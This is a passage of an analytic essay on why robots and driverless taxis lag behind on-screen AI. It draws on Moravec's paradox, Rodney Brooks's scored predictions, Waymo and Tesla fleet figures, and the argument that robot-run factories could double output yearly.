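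Even a strict compute bottleneck would not stop progress while companies keep adding hardware. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in eighteen months, which is about a doubling every year. If labour were abundant and compute the only constraint, research output in this production function would grow in proportion to compute, so it would also roughly double every year. That growth would slow when construction did, so waiting times for turbines, memory and grid connections would determine the pace of AI research, and a forecaster would have to treat AI much more like a physical technology.

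## Robots and driverless vehicles

Physical limits affect AI again when it has to move something. Robots and driverless cars are a fairly clean test of how much those limits matter, because engineers now train them with methods similar to those they use for on-screen tasks. A chatbot is a neural network that predicts the next word, and many recent robots use the same kind of network to predict their next motor movement. If AI improves much faster at on-screen tasks, worse learning methods for robots and cars are unlikely to be the reason.

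OpenAI worked on both robots and language models, so its history comes close to a test of the two kinds of technology within one company. In 2019 one of its teams taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using simulated practice that would have taken about 13,000 years in real time. The hand solved a fully scrambled cube in 20% of attempts. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said the company progressed much faster where it had plenty of data. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which grew out of its language models trained on text from the web.

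### Why robots lag

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers now call this *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

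If people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them, they will expect robots too soon and reasoning programs too late. The 2016 survey of AI researchers fits this explanation well, since their forecast for folding laundry was too early and the one for proving theorems now looks decades too late. The engineering theories of improvement rates did not explain why people misjudge progress.

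Moravec's division between easy and hard tasks does not match the division between physical and information technology, though. Recognising a cat in a photograph is pure information processing, yet it was one of the hard tasks until about 2012, when neural networks trained on a million labelled pictures began to do it well. This suggests that a lack of data is part of what holds robots back.

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. For Google's RT-1 robot program of 2022, people spent 17 months steering 13 robots through about 130,000 short tasks, or roughly twenty a day for each robot. Meta, by comparison, trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion fragments of words, most of which people had already written for other reasons. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robot makers are also collecting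 the wrong data. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he argues that their training methods ignore force and inertia, which a robot has to control to close a heavy door gently or steady a person who leans on it.

Practice is also slow for robots. A program can play thousands of games at once, but better software can't make a dropped cup fall faster. Real practice also wears out gears and cables. One of Brooks's factory robots ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down, and 13,000 years of practice would take more than 3,000 machines running that long. Simulation avoids the wear, but it represents friction and soft objects poorly, so skills learned in simulation often fail with real objects.

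Robot hardware is another obstacle. Brooks puts the battery life of walking humanoid robots in minutes. Some makers advertise two hours or more, but a factory shift lasts eight. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting it can make the robot fall on someone. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy. Many makers now build small, light robots, which are safer but too weak to help an old person out of bed.

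Failures also do more harm in the street than on a screen. In late 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and disbanded Cruise a year later. Cars that run the same software can also fail at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a stop sign but sometimes to ask staff for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions, which can delay ambulances.

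### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He judged how hard each technology would be by how much of it people had already built and run at scale, not by whether it was physical or informational. By that rule, electric cars and reusable rockets were easy, because manufacturers had made cars for over a century and rockets for decades. Flying cars and the hyperloop, a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube, were hard because so many of their parts would be new.

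Brooks expected adoption to be slow even when a technology was ready, and he gave an example from software. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the Internet in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses, but 99% of traffic still used the old one in 2014. Brooks admitted that his own rules would have predicted a complete switch by about 2010.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | His date | Result |
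|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | Not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
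| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | Not before 2025 | None by mid-2026 |
| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | None by mid-2026 |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |

Most of these forecasts give a "not before" date. Such a forecast is right whether the technology arrives on that date, fifty years later or never, so scoring it can only show that Brooks was too pessimistic. Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener had the opposite fault, because it could only show that forecasts were too early. Brooks's good score is therefore strong evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 were wrong, but weak evidence that he could predict when technologies would arrive. He recognises part of this, and concluded in January 2026 that he had been a little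 too optimistic overall.

He was too optimistic about electric cars, which he had classed as easy, and about a conversational assistant with a long memory, which he expected to be in use by 2025. But although he was a well-informed sceptic, one large physical machine, SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 rocket, did better than he expected. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year.

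Brooks's clearest error of pessimism concerns taxis. By his own account, Waymo was offering San Francisco a service that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He does not mark the prediction wrong, because people in 2018 were promising cars that needed no human help, and Waymo's cars call on remote staff. In January he wrote that the cars were believed to need this help every few miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports regulators' figures for the third quarter of 2026 that work out to one remote-assistance stop every 200 miles or so. The count may leave out help given while a car keeps moving. Even with remote help, passengers got the ride Brooks described eight years before the earliest date he gave.

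Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he thought the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment and might never appear. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis in Austin seemed to be operating fully autonomously by August. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518 of the registered cars by late November. In the summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks marked his fifty-city prediction correct early, arguing that Waymo could not go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo already had 15 by October, so it would need to more than triple that number, which still looks unlikely.

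### Driverless taxis and humanoid robots

The enthusiasts missed by much more than Brooks did. He keeps a list of twenty dated promises about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recorded a bolder promise from April 2019, when Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo's service in a suburb of Phoenix then had about 1,500 monthly users. In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, and in September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Waymo drives about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla. The two companies together probably run well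 under 1% of the million cars Musk promised. Brooks's own test in 2018 was whether operators made money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division has other businesses.

Targets for humanoid robots now resemble the taxi promises of 2017. In March 2025 Musk told Tesla staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and 50,000 the next. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in development and was not doing any material factory work. He expected no significant production before the end of the year.

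The humanoid robots that did paid work in 2025 had narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit carries plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia. By November 2025 it had moved 100,000 of them in about 17 months, or some 200 a day. Another American company, Figure, reported that its robots had worked at a BMW factory for eleven months, placing more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. A full-time worker works that many hours in about seven months. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows.

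Homes are harder for robots than factories. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried a home robot called Neo in October 2025, a person steered it by remote control, and it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Even if every humanoid in the world went to an American home, production would have to grow nearly fourfold every year to reach that number. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, so one year of such growth is possible, but five in a row would be extraordinary for a machine that costs as much as a car.

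Driverless cars are years ahead of humanoid robots, although both are physical and rely on learned software. Driving is a simpler physical task. A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, and needs to avoid hitting things. A humanoid with five-fingered hands has around eighty joints, by Brooks's count, and needs to handle objects. Brooks predicts that the robot hands in ordinary use in 2036 will still be far worse than human hands. He has a commercial interest in the matter, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but several founders of humanoid companies also said at an industry meeting in late 2025 that expectations were ahead of the technology.

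Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robotic machines were more accurate than those about other technologies, so the older record does not support a general rule that robots arrive late. Grouping robots with computers may hide a weaker record for robots alone, and the study was published in 2013, too early to include the promises about driverless taxis. Still, the finding suggests that delays come less from robots in general than from particular jobs, especially handling unfamiliar objects among people.

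### Robots that build robots

Some researchers think sufficiently capable AI would remove most of these obstacles itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI able to do all mental work would soon transform the physical economy too, in three stages. At first AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-run factories would build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year with technology like today's. Eventually tiny machines resembling Drexler's assemblers would copy themselves in days or weeks.

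A country cannot grow very fast just by building machines, because machines need workers and the number of workers hardly rises. If factories could also make robots to do the workers' jobs, that limit would disappear. Suppose a million dollars' worth of factories and robots produces $800,000 worth of new ones each year, while $100,000 worth wears out. If the new machines start producing as soon as they are ready, the stock doubles in about a year.

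Small fleets already grow at that pace. Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, or one doubling a year. Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the plan allows 14 months for a fivefold increase, or one doubling every six months. Waymo can buy vehicles from existing factories, but doubling a whole industrial economy means doubling its mines, steelworks and power stations at the same time. Nautilus raised this objection to Aschenbrenner's robot factories.

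The opposing view is that smarter planning does not speed up building, testing or getting permission. TSMC's Arizona factory took more than four years, and new American power plants have waited about five years for a grid connection. Even Waymo, with an established service, stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 after safety incidents. Better engineers can shorten the design work, but they still need a great many miles of testing to find a failure that happens once in a hundred million miles.

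A rough calculation shows how much such delays matter. Going from 100,000 robots to about 800 million takes 13 doublings, or 13 years at one a year. If robots got better at building robots, so that each doubling took a quarter less time than the one before, all 13 would take just under four years. But if every doubling included a fixed six months for permits, testing and grid connections, and only the other six months of the first doubling shrank by a quarter each time, the 13 doublings would take about eight and a half years. Delays of this size would more than double the time needed, but the expansion would still be faster than any in economic history.

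Governments can also remove some delays. During the Second World War Germany built 5,200 V-2 rockets in about two years, by Brooks's figures, and launched more than 3,000 of them at targets in eight months. No modern rocket has come close to that rate. The pace was physically possible, but laws and morals normally forbid the means Germany used, which were slave labour and a disregard for safety that no lawful company could copy. Permits are weaker obstacles than physical limits because a government that feared falling behind a rival could waive them, and some might do so for robot factories.

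Robot-run factories need capable robot hands, which Brooks does not expect before 2036. AI might bring them sooner by designing better hands and more realistic simulations, but its greatest successes so far have come in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. Engineers can check a robot hand only by using it. The stage in which AI directs human workers does not need robot hands, so it could begin well before good humanoids exist. Its early signs would be rising output per worker in factories and on building sites, rather than a growing number of robots.
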